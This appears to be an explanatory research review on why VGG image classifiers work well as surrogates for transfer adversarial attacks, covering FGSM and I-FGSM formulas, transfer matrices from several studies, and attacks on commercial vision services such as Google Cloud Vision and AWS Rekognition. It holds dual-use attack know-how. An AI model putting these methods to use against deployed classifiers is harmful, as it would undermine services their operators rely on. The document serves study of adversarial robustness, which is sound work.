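# Why VGG networks make strong surrogates for transfer attacks

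## VGG networks and how transfer attacks are measured

VGG is a family of convolutional neural networks for classifying photographs. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, and its name comes from their Oxford group, the Visual Geometry Group. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and took second place in the classification part of that year's ImageNet competition. Newer designs surpassed its accuracy within about a year.

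An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker often has no access to the classifier they want to fool, called the target. In a transfer attack, they compute the change on another classifier whose weights they hold, called the surrogate, and then try the altered image on the target. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran transfer attacks between 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that VGG-16 and VGG-19 made the best surrogates, ahead of networks that classify ordinary photographs considerably better.

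### The networks

VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through thirteen convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and produces one grid of numbers, called a channel, for each filter. The thirteen layers come in five groups: two layers of 64 channels, two of 128, three of 256, three of 512 and another three of 512. Every filter covers 3 × 3 positions and moves one position at a time. A ReLU function follows each convolution and sets negative values to zero. Each group ends in a max-pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so the five groups halve the grid's height and width five times, from 224 to 7. The resulting 7 × 7 × 512 values pass through two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each and a third with 1,000 outputs, one per class.

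VGG-19 has one extra convolutional layer in each of the last three groups and is otherwise the same.

Simonyan and Zisserman chose small filters because a stack of three 3 × 3 layers covers the same 7 × 7 window as a single 7 × 7 layer, with 27C² weights instead of 49C² (for C channels) and three ReLUs instead of one. VGG-16 still has 138 million parameters, most of them in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The first of these layers has 7 × 7 × 512 × 4,096 weights, or about 103 million.

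The original VGG lacks skip connections and batch normalization, which later networks rely on. Without skip connections, the only path from pixels to output runs through every layer in turn. Batch normalization, which other researchers published in 2015, rescales activations with the mean and variance of the current training batch. Simonyan and Zisserman tried an older kind of normalization in an 11-layer version, but it didn't improve accuracy, so they left it out of the deeper ones. To get the deeper versions to train, they first trained the 11-layer network and copied some of its layers over as a starting point. They later found that a better random initialization would have made this unnecessary.

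ResNet has both features. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, built it from blocks that compute

y = F(x) + x

where F, the residual module, is a short stack of two or three convolutions and the added x is the skip connection. They put batch normalization after every convolution, and they replaced VGG's large fully connected layers with an average over each channel followed by a single 1,000-way layer. With these changes they could train 152 layers.

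DenseNet, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, proposed, has still more shortcuts. Within a block, each layer takes as input the outputs of all earlier layers, concatenated instead of summed:

x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x₀, x₁, …, x_ℓ₋₁])

Here H_ℓ is batch normalization, then ReLU, then convolution. The ImageNet versions apply this sequence twice per layer, first with a 1 × 1 convolution and then with a 3 × 3 one. Because every layer can reuse the outputs of earlier layers, each adds only 32 new channels in the standard ImageNet versions, which keeps the parameter count low.

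Su and colleagues list the figures below for the networks they compared. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier gives the correct class its highest score. ResNet-v2 is a revised version of ResNet.

| Network | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 accuracy | Skip connections | Batch normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 | 71.5% | no | no |
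| VGG-19 | 19 | 144 | 71.1% | no | no |
| ResNet-v2-50 | 50 | 25.7 | 75.6% | yes | yes |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 152 | 60.6 | 77.8% | yes | yes |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 8.2 | 74.9% | yes | yes |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 29.0 | 77.6% | yes | yes |

Accuracy figures shift by a few points with the test procedure. He et al. averaged over ten crops of each image and measured a top-1 error of 28.07% for VGG-16 and 21.43% for their own ResNet-152. The gap between the two networks is six to seven points under either procedure.

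A newer version of VGG adds batch normalization. PyTorch's catalogue of pretrained networks, *Models and pre-trained weights*, lists VGG-16 at 71.6% accuracy without it and 73.4% with it, and VGG-19 at 72.4% and 74.2%. After training, a batch normalization layer normally uses stored statistics, so it multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another constant. Folding those constants into the preceding convolution would give a plain VGG-16 that computes exactly the same function. If the two versions differ as surrogates (experiments on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 bear on this), the difference must therefore come from the trained weights, since the architectures are effectively identical at attack time.

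### Computing a perturbation

If a classifier correctly assigns the label y to an image x, an adversarial perturbation is a small change to x that makes the classifier output a different label. "Small" usually means no pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit ε, often 16 on the 0–255 scale.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why such tiny changes are enough. For a linear classifier with output w·x, moving every input value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The change in output therefore grows with n even when ε is fixed, and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

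Real networks are only roughly linear, so the attack uses the gradient of the training loss J in place of w. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

In a made-up example with ε = 16, four pixels have values 120, 64, 250 and 9, and the loss gradient at those pixels is 0.020, −0.005, 0.001 and −0.030. One step moves each pixel by 16 in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives 136, 48, 266 and −7. The last two are outside the legal range, so they become 255 and 0. If the loss were linear, it would rise by 0.020 × 16 + 0.005 × 16 + 0.001 × 5 + 0.030 × 9 = 0.675. The third pixel moves as far as it can despite contributing almost nothing, because the step uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size.

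Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the iterative version, I-FGSM. It takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within 0–255. They used α = 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps for ε = 16. In the example, the first step gives 121, 63, 251 and 8. If the gradient at the second pixel then turns positive, the next step returns that pixel to 64. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step. If the gradient at the first pixel stays positive, that pixel climbs to 136 and stays there.

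A transfer attack computes gradients only on the surrogate. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must cause a specific wrong label that the attacker chose, which is much harder.

### Reading a transfer matrix

The basic measurement is the transfer success rate, the share of images perturbed on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. A target with 71.5% accuracy misclassifies 28.5% of unperturbed images, and counting those would credit the attacker with the target's ordinary mistakes. The strict remedy is to keep only images that every classifier in the study gets right before perturbation. This can exclude most of the images. Of the 1,000 test images that Su and colleagues drew, only 327 met that condition for all 18 networks.

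Studies usually report the rates as a matrix, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) includes a small one. It is based on 100 images that all five of the study's networks classified correctly, and a one-step attack that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. The paper reports the target's remaining accuracy, where lower means a better attack. The table here gives success rates, which are 100 minus those figures, and adds the two columns of averages.

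| Surrogate | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | Average, all five | Average without diagonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 96 | 87 | 87 | 80 | 88 | 87.6 | 85.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | 96 | 89 | 77 | 87 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 75 | 81 | 95 | 75 | 86 | 82.4 | 79.3 |
| VGG-16 | 80 | 84 | 85 | 99 | 93 | 88.2 | 85.5 |
| GoogLeNet | 75 | 75 | 83 | 81 | 99 | 82.6 | 78.5 |

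Each row of the matrix shows how good a surrogate is, and each column shows how easy a target is to fool. GoogLeNet (an Inception network from 2014) is easy to fool from every surrogate. The matrix need not be symmetric. Images perturbed on ResNet-101 fool ResNet-50 in 89% of cases, while images perturbed on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-101 in 81%.

In the diagonal cells, the surrogate and target are the same network, so these cells measure how well the attack works when the attacker already has the target's weights, rather than how well it transfers. Including them in the averages changes how the surrogates rank. Without the diagonal, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 tie at 85.5. With it, VGG-16 appears to win, only because the attack on VGG-16 itself worked on 99 images instead of 96. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet also swap places. These margins are tiny, since with 100 images one point in a cell is a single image,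 but a ranking table would still show them.

Cells where the surrogate and target belong to the same family cause a milder version of the problem. The three ResNets form a block in the top left corner of the matrix, so each ResNet surrogate has two other ResNets among its four targets, whereas VGG-16 has no other VGG. Transfer rates in this block are not much higher than in the surrounding cells. The difference was larger in the 18-network comparison, where Su and colleagues report I-FGSM transfer close to 100% between different depths of ResNet, of DenseNet and of VGG. Each ResNet and DenseNet in that comparison had two targets from its own family and each VGG had one, so a plain row average, if anything, favoured the ResNets and DenseNets over the VGGs.

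### Choices that can reorder the surrogates

The tie between VGG-16 and ResNet-152 suggests that VGG's advantage depends on the set-up, perhaps most obviously on the choice of targets. If GoogLeNet were the only target in the matrix above, VGG-16 would beat ResNet-152 by 93 to 88. If the targets were ResNet-101 and ResNet-50, ResNet-152 would win by an average of 87 to 84.5.

Transfer also gets easier as the budget ε grows, and at some point every surrogate succeeds nearly every time, so they can't be ranked. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at ε = 16 because people perceive changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Liu and colleagues used an average (root-mean-square) change of about 23.5 per pixel value, more than a budget of 16 permits, which may be part of why no cell in their matrix falls below 75%.

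Taking more steps strengthens an attack when the attacker holds the target's weights. Kurakin and colleagues found I-FGSM more damaging than FGSM on an Inception network for ε below 48. But for untargeted transfer, Su and colleagues found that FGSM did at least as well as I-FGSM, and that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps. A likely explanation is that later steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate. How quickly that happens could well vary between architectures, so a ranking of surrogates from one-step attacks does not necessarily hold for 20 steps.

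Naming an architecture also doesn't specify which weights the experimenters used. PyTorch offers two sets for ResNet-50, one with 76.1% accuracy and one with 80.9%, and warns that the "default" set may change between versions of the library. Code that loads the default set can therefore load a different surrogate a few years later. VGG-16 is slightly more accurate than VGG-19 with the weights that Su and colleagues used, but slightly less accurate with PyTorch's.

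Finally, networks accept different image sizes, so an image perturbed for the surrogate may need to be converted to the target's size. Su and colleagues found that resizing the perturbed image could cut the success rate significantly. They instead cropped the centre when the target took smaller images and added a white border when it took larger ones. A study that resizes images may therefore understate a surrogate's transfer success because of its input size.

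### Why the result is odd

VGG-16 was a better surrogate than the ResNets and DenseNets, even though it is older, lacks the components they share, and is six points less accurate than the deepest ResNet in the comparison. Most people would guess that the best classifier makes the best surrogate, because the targets are mostly accurate modern networks and an accurate surrogate should have more in common with them. Sharing the targets' design should also help, as the near-perfect transfer within families suggests.

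The matrix doesn't show which of VGG's differences is responsible, because depth, skip connections, normalization, the large fully connected layers and the training recipe all change at once. Separating their effects requires networks that differ in only one respect, and a few such pairs already exist. One is VGG-16 with and without batch normalization. Another comes from He and colleagues, who trained a 34-layer network with batch normalization but no skip connections as a control for ResNet-34. The control had a top-1 error of 28.54%, against 25.03% for ResNet-34. They were studying accuracy and did not attack either network.

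## The 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers

Su and colleagues tested whether the gains in ImageNet accuracy since 2012 had made classifiers easier to attack. They measured how large a perturbation it took to fool each of 18 networks and concluded that smaller perturbations generally fooled the more accurate networks. Their finding about VGG came from a side measurement of transfer between networks.

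### What they ran

The 18 networks belong to seven families: AlexNet (the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition), two VGGs, five Inception networks, three ResNets, three DenseNets, three MobileNets (small networks for phones) and NASNet, whose building blocks were found by automated search. Their top-1 accuracy ranges from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet. Each network served as a surrogate for the 17 others, giving 306 surrogate-target pairs.

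Su and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and, for each surrogate, excluded the images it already misclassified. They ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which aim for a specific one, on each remaining image. The target was either a random label or the label to which the surrogate gave the lowest probability.

They used four attacks. Two were FGSM and I-FGSM, with one difference from the version of Kurakin and colleagues: for T steps they set the step size to ε/T. The third, C&W (after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner), has no fixed budget. It looks for a small perturbation by minimizing

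λ · f(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of the chosen label, −κ)

The second term of the first line is the squared distance from the original image, and λ balances the two terms. The function f falls until the chosen label leads all others by a margin κ, so a larger κ requires a more confident mistake and usually a larger perturbation. The fourth attack, EAD-L1, adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation on fewer pixels.

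For untargeted attacks, the study measured the share of perturbed images that the target model misclassified, including images on which the attack had failed against the surrogate. For targeted attacks, it used a lenient score, the share of images for which the chosen label was among the target model's five highest-scoring classes.

The paper doesn't describe excluding images that the target gets wrong without any attack, so the rates probably include some ordinary mistakes. This shouldn't favour VGG, because a less accurate surrogate discards more of the hard images before the attack starts, which leaves an easier set for the targets. Su and colleagues repeated the measurements of perturbation size on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, but they published no transfer matrix for those images.

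### The stripes

Su and colleagues plotted the results as heatmaps, with a row for each surrogate and a column for each target. The rows for VGG-16 and VGG-19 formed visible stripes because images perturbed on them fooled targets from every family. Most other surrogates had high success rates only on targets from their own family. They suggested that an attacker could identify a hidden network by sending it images perturbed on each family and seeing which ones fool it.

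The paper reports that adversarial examples made on VGG networks transferred significantly better than those made on any other network, for both targeted and untargeted attacks and with every attack method. The text doesn't give the size of the difference. It also states that the most transferable family may vary with the attack, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

Transfer was sometimes lopsided. With I-FGSM at the largest budget, images perturbed on VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, but images perturbed on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. One such pair doesn't show that VGG-16 is a good surrogate, since Inception-v2 might be an easy target. The stripe is better evidence because it runs across all the columns.

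Su and colleagues suggest in one sentence that the result might come from "the simple convolutional nature of VGG networks", which they call the stem of all other networks. They seem to mean that later designs still contain something like VGG's stacked convolutions, so a perturbation that exploits those works on the later designs too. They didn't test this. AlexNet counts against the simplest version of the idea, because it is older than VGG, just as plain and much shallower, yet it was not among the best surrogates. That might be because AlexNet's first two layers use 11 × 11 and 5 × 5 filters, which later networks mostly dropped.

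### Budgets far above 16

The I-FGSM heatmaps use ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in the paper's formulas and from −0.5 to 0.5 in *Adversarial Survey*, the code that Su and colleagues published, so these budgets equal 25.5, 51 and 76.5 on the usual 0–255 scale. With the largest budget, a mid-grey pixel of 128 can end up anywhere between 51.5 and 204.5. The common limit of 16 is about a fifth of the largest budget.

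FGSM with ε = 0.3 changes nearly every pixel value by 76.5, and even random noise can fool classifiers at less than half that size. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to their 100 test images. Noise with a root-mean-square change of 23.6 per pixel value fooled ResNet-152 on 17% of the images and GoogLeNet on 33%. At 36.5, the largest change they tried, it fooled them on 33% and 64%.

The VGG stripes appeared at all three I-FGSM budgets, so they don't depend on the largest. But even the smallest budget is well above 16, and the comparison doesn't show how the networks rank at smaller budgets.

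Attacks with the same ε can also change an image by different amounts. With ε = 76.5 and ten steps of 7.65, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by the full 76.5, while a pixel that goes up six times and down four times ends only 15.3 from where it started. I-FGSM therefore makes larger changes on a surrogate whose gradient signs stay steady from step to step, and larger changes usually transfer better. This may be part of the reason Su and colleagues saw better transfer with fewer steps, since a single step moves every pixel by the full ε.

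C&W and EAD-L1 have a related problem. Su and colleagues point out that the range of output scores differs between networks, so the same margin κ is much harder to reach on some than on others. Almost no attack reached κ = 40 on one of the MobileNets, although that network was among the easiest to fool. Perturbations computed with the same κ on two surrogates can differ considerably in size.

### When the surrogate determines the size

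In an earlier study, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, two versions of GoogLeNet and three ResNets, and found that images perturbed on the ResNets generally transferred best.

The researchers used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, that all eight networks classified correctly. They moved each image along a direction computed from the surrogate's gradient, stopping as soon as its classification changed. In their example, a photograph of a tiger shark, the resulting perturbation had a Euclidean length of 15.8 and a largest pixel change of 1 for VGG-16, compared with 165.9 and 9 for ResNet-152.

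Rozsa and colleagues attribute the ResNets' better transfer to these stronger perturbations, which seems right. An attacker with a perturbation budget of 16 has no reason to stop at 1 just because VGG-16 already misclassifies the image. So the result doesn't contradict the VGG stripes, although it could easily be cited as if it did.

Transfer rates were low throughout. In attacks using the sign of the gradient, 29.0% of the images perturbed on VGG-16 also fooled VGG-19, and 27.6% of those perturbed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16. The rate was 12.1% from ResNet-101 to ResNet-50 and 8.0% in the other direction. Perturbations transferred more than twice as often between the two VGGs as between these two ResNets, even though the VGG perturbations were smaller.

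Rozsa and colleagues also concluded that more accurate networks need larger perturbations, the opposite of what Su and colleagues found two years later. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues kept moving in the direction chosen at the start, while Su and colleagues recomputed the gradient at every step and also aimed for a chosen label. The line that Su and colleagues fitted to their I-FGSM results gives a necessary change of about 6.5 on the 0–255 scale for VGG-16 and 4.7 for ResNet-v2-152. They saw the same trend with C&W. When attacks stop as soon as they succeed, the ResNets can therefore end up with larger perturbations in one study and the VGGs in another. Larger perturbations may have helped the VGGs as surrogates under C&W and EAD-L1 in the 2018 comparison.

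In Liu and colleagues' data, images perturbed on VGG-16 with a gentle optimization attack fooled the other networks in 10.3% of cases on average, against 9.5% for ResNet-152. But the changes made on VGG-16 were about a quarter larger (a root-mean-square change of 1.55 against 1.25).

### Rankings at equal size

Liu and colleagues removed most of the size problem in their main experiments, where the average change was between 22.5 and 24 for every surrogate. VGG-16 and ResNet-152 tied there under a one-step attack along the gradient. The same paper has results for FGSM and for an attack that runs an optimizer for 100 steps to lower the probability of the correct label. Besides top-1 success, it reports a stricter measure that requires the correct label to drop out of the target's five highest-scoring classes. The table below converts all of these results to success rates in percent and averages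 them over the four other networks.

| Surrogate | Gradient step, top-1 | Gradient step, top-5 | FGSM, top-1 | FGSM, top-5 | Optimizer, top-1 | Optimizer, top-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 77.8 | 52.3 | 84.8 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 83.5 | 65.3 | 74.3 | 52.0 | 81.8 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 62.3 | 72.5 | 50.8 | 79.5 | 58.5 |
| VGG-16 | 85.5 | 68.3 | 81.0 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
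| GoogLeNet | 78.5 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 35.0 | 67.5 | 38.0 |

VGG-16 and ResNet-152 tied again under the optimizer when only the top label counted. On the stricter measure, VGG-16 led by 12 points with FGSM, almost 10 with the optimizer, and only about one with the plain gradient step. On that measure, with FGSM and the optimizer, VGG-16 was also a better surrogate against each ResNet than either of the other two ResNets. Its average change under the optimizer was the smallest of the five networks, so the size of the change can't explain its lead.

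These results come from 100 images and a perturbation still above 16. The perturbation's size probably also contributes to the top-1 ties, because when most images already fool the target, top-1 success separates the surrogates less well than the harder measure does.

The targeted results of Liu and colleagues show no meaningful VGG advantage. With the optimization-based attack, the chosen label reached the target model's top five predictions for 4.3% of the images perturbed on VGG-16 and for 4.8 to 6% of those perturbed on the ResNets, whose rates were raised mostly by transfer to other ResNets. Su and colleagues reported a VGG lead on their targeted measure, but at rates this low a few images determine the ranking, and later targeted comparisons are more informative.

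Evidence at a small, equal perturbation budget comes from a different kind of attack. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single perturbation that fools a network on most images. Their algorithm starts with no perturbation and goes through 10,000 training images. If the current perturbation doesn't change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would, then trims the total so that no pixel value moves by more than 10. It repeats this until the perturbation works on enough of the images.

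One perturbation was computed for each of six networks and tested on the others, using all 50,000 validation images. The figures below are the percentage of images whose predicted label changed. This differs slightly from the usual success rate because it includes images the target had already misclassified. CaffeNet is a close relative of AlexNet. VGG-F comes from the same Oxford group as VGG-16 but has only eight layers and also resembles AlexNet.

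| Surrogate | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average without diagonal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 50.4 |
| CaffeNet | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| VGG-19 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
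| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 | 47.1 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues single out VGG-19, whose perturbation changed every other network's label on more than 53% of images. VGG-16 did slightly better on average. Perturbations transfer easily between the two VGG networks, but without those results the averages are still 59.8% for VGG-16 and 58.2% for VGG-19, well ahead of the rest. These results came two years before the 18-network comparison and used a budget below 16, so the VGG advantage does not depend on large budgets.

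ResNet-152 was fooled by its own perturbation more often than VGG-16 was (84.0% against 78.3%), but it was a much worse surrogate. A more successful attack on the surrogate therefore doesn't explain VGG-16's lead.

The matrix also shows that plain convolutions, without shortcuts or branches, don't by themselves explain VGG-16's strength as a surrogate. VGG-F and CaffeNet are plain stacks of layers too, but attacks made on them fool GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on only 47 to 48% of images, compared with 56.5% and 63.4% for attacks made on VGG-16.

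Yet the advantage also disappears under another universal attack with the same limit of 10. *Fast Feature Fool* (2017) uses no images or labels, and instead optimizes a perturbation to increase the activations of the surrogate's convolutional layers. The perturbation computed on VGG-16 fooled four other networks on 41.5% of images on average, compared with 41.3% for VGG-F and 36.7% for VGG-19. GoogLeNet was harder to fool from VGG-16 (34.3%) and VGG-19 (30.7%) than from VGG-F (38.6%).

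The figures fit two explanations. VGG's strength as a surrogate may lie in the gradient of its classification loss, which this attack does not use. Or the attack may just work badly on deep VGGs, since the VGG-16 perturbation fooled VGG-16 itself on only 47.1% of images.

### Borders and borrowed weights

Image size could have affected the 2018 ranking independently of architecture. According to the published code, VGG, DenseNet, MobileNet and the two oldest Inception networks took images of 224 × 224 pixels, the ResNets and later Inceptions 299 × 299, and NASNet 331 × 331. An image perturbed on VGG-16 was therefore padded with a white border for larger networks, and filled only 56% of a ResNet's input and 46% of NASNet's. Targets may misclassify some padded images because of the border alone, which would add to VGG's success rate. An image perturbed on a ResNet was cropped to fit the 224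 × 224 networks, which removed 44% of it.

This could have inflated VGG's lead over the ResNets, but it can't explain the lead over the DenseNets, because images perturbed on DenseNets were the same size as those perturbed on VGG and got the same border.

Su and colleagues took most of the networks' weights from Google's TensorFlow-Slim collection, AlexNet's from the Caffe project and the DenseNets' from a separate GitHub repository. The networks also had different label sets. The code treats VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet as having 1,000 classes and the others as having an extra "background" class.

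Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured how much the training recipe can affect transfer. They trained ten copies of the same network from different random starting points, perturbed CIFAR-10 images (32 × 32 pixels, ten classes) on one copy and tested them on another. The attack was PGD, which is I-FGSM from a random start, with 40 steps and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. For an 11-layer VGG with batch normalization, the transfer rate was 83% after training with stochastic gradient descent and 49% after training with the Adam optimizer. For ResNet-18, the rates were 90% and 98%. The random starting point made little difference in comparison.

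These rates are between copies of one architecture, so they don't show how the choice of optimizer would change a ranking of different architectures. But a 34-point gap between optimizers is large enough to make any ranking based on downloaded weights seem unreliable.

Ravikumar and colleagues also compared architectures, but trained every network themselves. They used four VGGs, four ResNet-type networks and a DenseNet, and averaged results over five training runs of each. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made on VGGs transferred to ResNets better than the reverse, and the VGG surrogates had consistently high average transfer rates. They recommended that attackers use VGG. The ResNets were also the easiest targets, which a paper they cite attributes to skip connections, so part of the difference between the two directions comes from how easy ResNets are to attack. The averages are better evidence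 for VGG, and family size can't have skewed them because there were as many ResNets as VGGs.

Their scoring favors VGG, though. They divided the number of images that fooled the target by the number that fooled the surrogate, which left out images that failed to fool the surrogate. On CIFAR-10 this made little difference for ResNet-18, where PGD nearly always succeeded. For the 11-layer VGG without batch normalization, PGD succeeded on about 7,000 images, while C&W, without a perturbation budget, could fool it on nearly 8,500. The reported transfer rate between copies of that VGG was 58.6%. Counting the failures, as Su and colleagues did, would lower it to about 49% if none of those images fooled the target.

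The 2018 comparison used ImageNet, where transfer rates were consistently much lower than on CIFAR-10, especially with C&W. Ravikumar and colleagues write that the CIFAR-10 trends hold on ImageNet only "to certain extent".

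## Surrogate depth, size and accuracy, tested on commercial image services

VGG-16 has fewer layers, more parameters and lower accuracy than the ResNets and DenseNets it beat as a surrogate in 2018. Any of these differences could make it a good surrogate, regardless of what its particular layers do. Su and colleagues attribute its success to simplicity, but VGG-16 is simple only in some senses. Its convolutional layers alone have fewer parameters than ResNet-50, but with its fully connected layers it has more than twice as many as ResNet-152.

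In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) call a surrogate complex if its loss on a given image varies a lot between copies trained on different samples of the same data. A perturbation that reaches a peak of one copy's loss may then have little effect on another copy, let alone on a different network. They found that attacks from less complex surrogates usually transfer better, but they warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, and their own neural networks had just two hidden layers of 50 units. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) connects this definition to smoothness, since a smoother loss has fewer separate peaks near an image and therefore lower complexity. By this definition, VGG-16 could be less complex than ResNet-152 despite its size.

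### The experiment on four services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) counted layers and parameters instead of estimating the variability of the loss, because that estimate takes too much computation for large networks. They attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud) and Baidu Cloud, commercial services whose networks and training data are secret.

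These services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels don't match ImageNet's. For example, a photograph of a baseball may be labeled "sports". For each of the experiment's ten ImageNet classes, the researchers looked at each service's labels for the original images and listed by hand the labels they would accept. A perturbed image counted as misclassified if no accepted label scored above a cutoff of 50% for Google and AWS or 10% for the other two.

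The researchers collected about 500 images per class and used 80% for training and the rest for validation and testing. They trained some of the ResNets from random weights and made the others by retraining only the last layer of a network already trained on all of ImageNet. They also varied the training images, using them as they were, with random distortions such as rotation, or with adversarial examples added. For each combination of surrogate and attack, they perturbed the same 200 images with a budget of 25.5 on the 0–255 scale.

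Of the 180 settings, 162 cover every combination of three surrogates (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50), two kinds of starting weights, three kinds of training data and nine attacks. The remaining 18 are just enough to run each attack once with VGG-16 and once with Inception-v3, so the comparison between families probably rests on far fewer measurements than the comparison between ResNet depths.

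To separate the factors, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the misclassification rates:

rate = service + starting weights + training data + attack + depth + error

The regression estimates a coefficient for each term. A coefficient of 0.05 for an attack means that it fools the services 5 percentage points more often than the baseline attack, averaged over the other factors. The regression adds the effects together, so it can't represent an attack that works well only with a VGG surrogate unless that combination has its own term.

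Most of the variation in success rates came from the services and the attacks. Averaged over all the ResNet settings, 23.2% of images fooled Google, 19.3% fooled Baidu, 7.1% fooled AWS and 6.4% fooled Aliyun. The service alone explained 64.5% of the variance in the rates. Adding the starting weights, training data and attack brought this to 89.9%, and adding depth left it at 89.9%.

### An isolated peak at VGG-16

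Among the ResNets, depth made almost no difference in attacks on object classification. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 each had a coefficient of 0.002 relative to ResNet-18, with a standard error of 0.003. In attacks on gender classification of face photographs, ResNet-18 did best, about one point ahead of ResNet-34 and two points ahead of ResNet-50. When the researchers attacked their own VGG-16 instead of a commercial service, ResNet-34 did best.

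They then ran a separate regression on four VGG surrogates, all with weights from ImageNet training. The baseline is VGG-11.

| Surrogate | Coefficient | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-13 | 0.0006 | 0.013 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0780 | 0.013 |
| VGG-19 | −0.0003 | 0.013 |

Adversarial images made with VGG-16 fooled the services 7.8 percentage points more often than those made with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were no different from VGG-11. Mao and colleagues conclude that surrogates of intermediate depth work best.

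The figures fit that description, but depth doesn't seem to explain them well. If transfer rose gradually to a best depth and then fell, VGG-13 or VGG-19 should show some of the gain, and neither does. Parameter count and ImageNet accuracy can't explain the peak either, because both rise from VGG-11 to VGG-19 in PyTorch's versions. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were about equally good surrogates in the earlier experiments.

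The peak could be an accident of training. The standard errors reflect how much the rates vary between attacks and services, but not between training runs, because there was only one network per depth. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports that two surrogates with the same architecture, algorithm and data, but different random starting weights, differed noticeably in how well their perturbations transferred. Testing several VGG-16s and VGG-19s from separate training runs would show whether the 7.8 points are due to the depth or to one set of weights.

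### VGG against ResNet and Inception

Mao and colleagues compared VGG-16, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 in a bar chart of results averaged over the four services, and concluded that no architecture dominates. They say this contradicts the 2018 result.

The paper's regression tables suggest something closer to a VGG-16 lead, at least over the ResNets. The table below gives the misclassification rate predicted by adding up the coefficients for each kind of surrogate, averaged over the services. These predictions are for networks with ImageNet weights and unmodified training images, and I-FGSM takes ten steps.

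| Surrogate | All nine attacks | FGSM | I-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNets | 12.6% | 19.8% | 12.8% |
| VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-19 | 14.0% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| VGG-16 | 21.8% | 36.7% | 21.4% |

These numbers are rough because the ResNet and VGG coefficients come from separate regressions, but they suggest that the VGG family as a whole had little advantage over the ResNets except under single-step attacks. This doesn't strictly contradict the bar chart, since a surrogate can lead on average without leading under every attack. The bar chart is the only evidence on Inception-v3, which has no similar regression.

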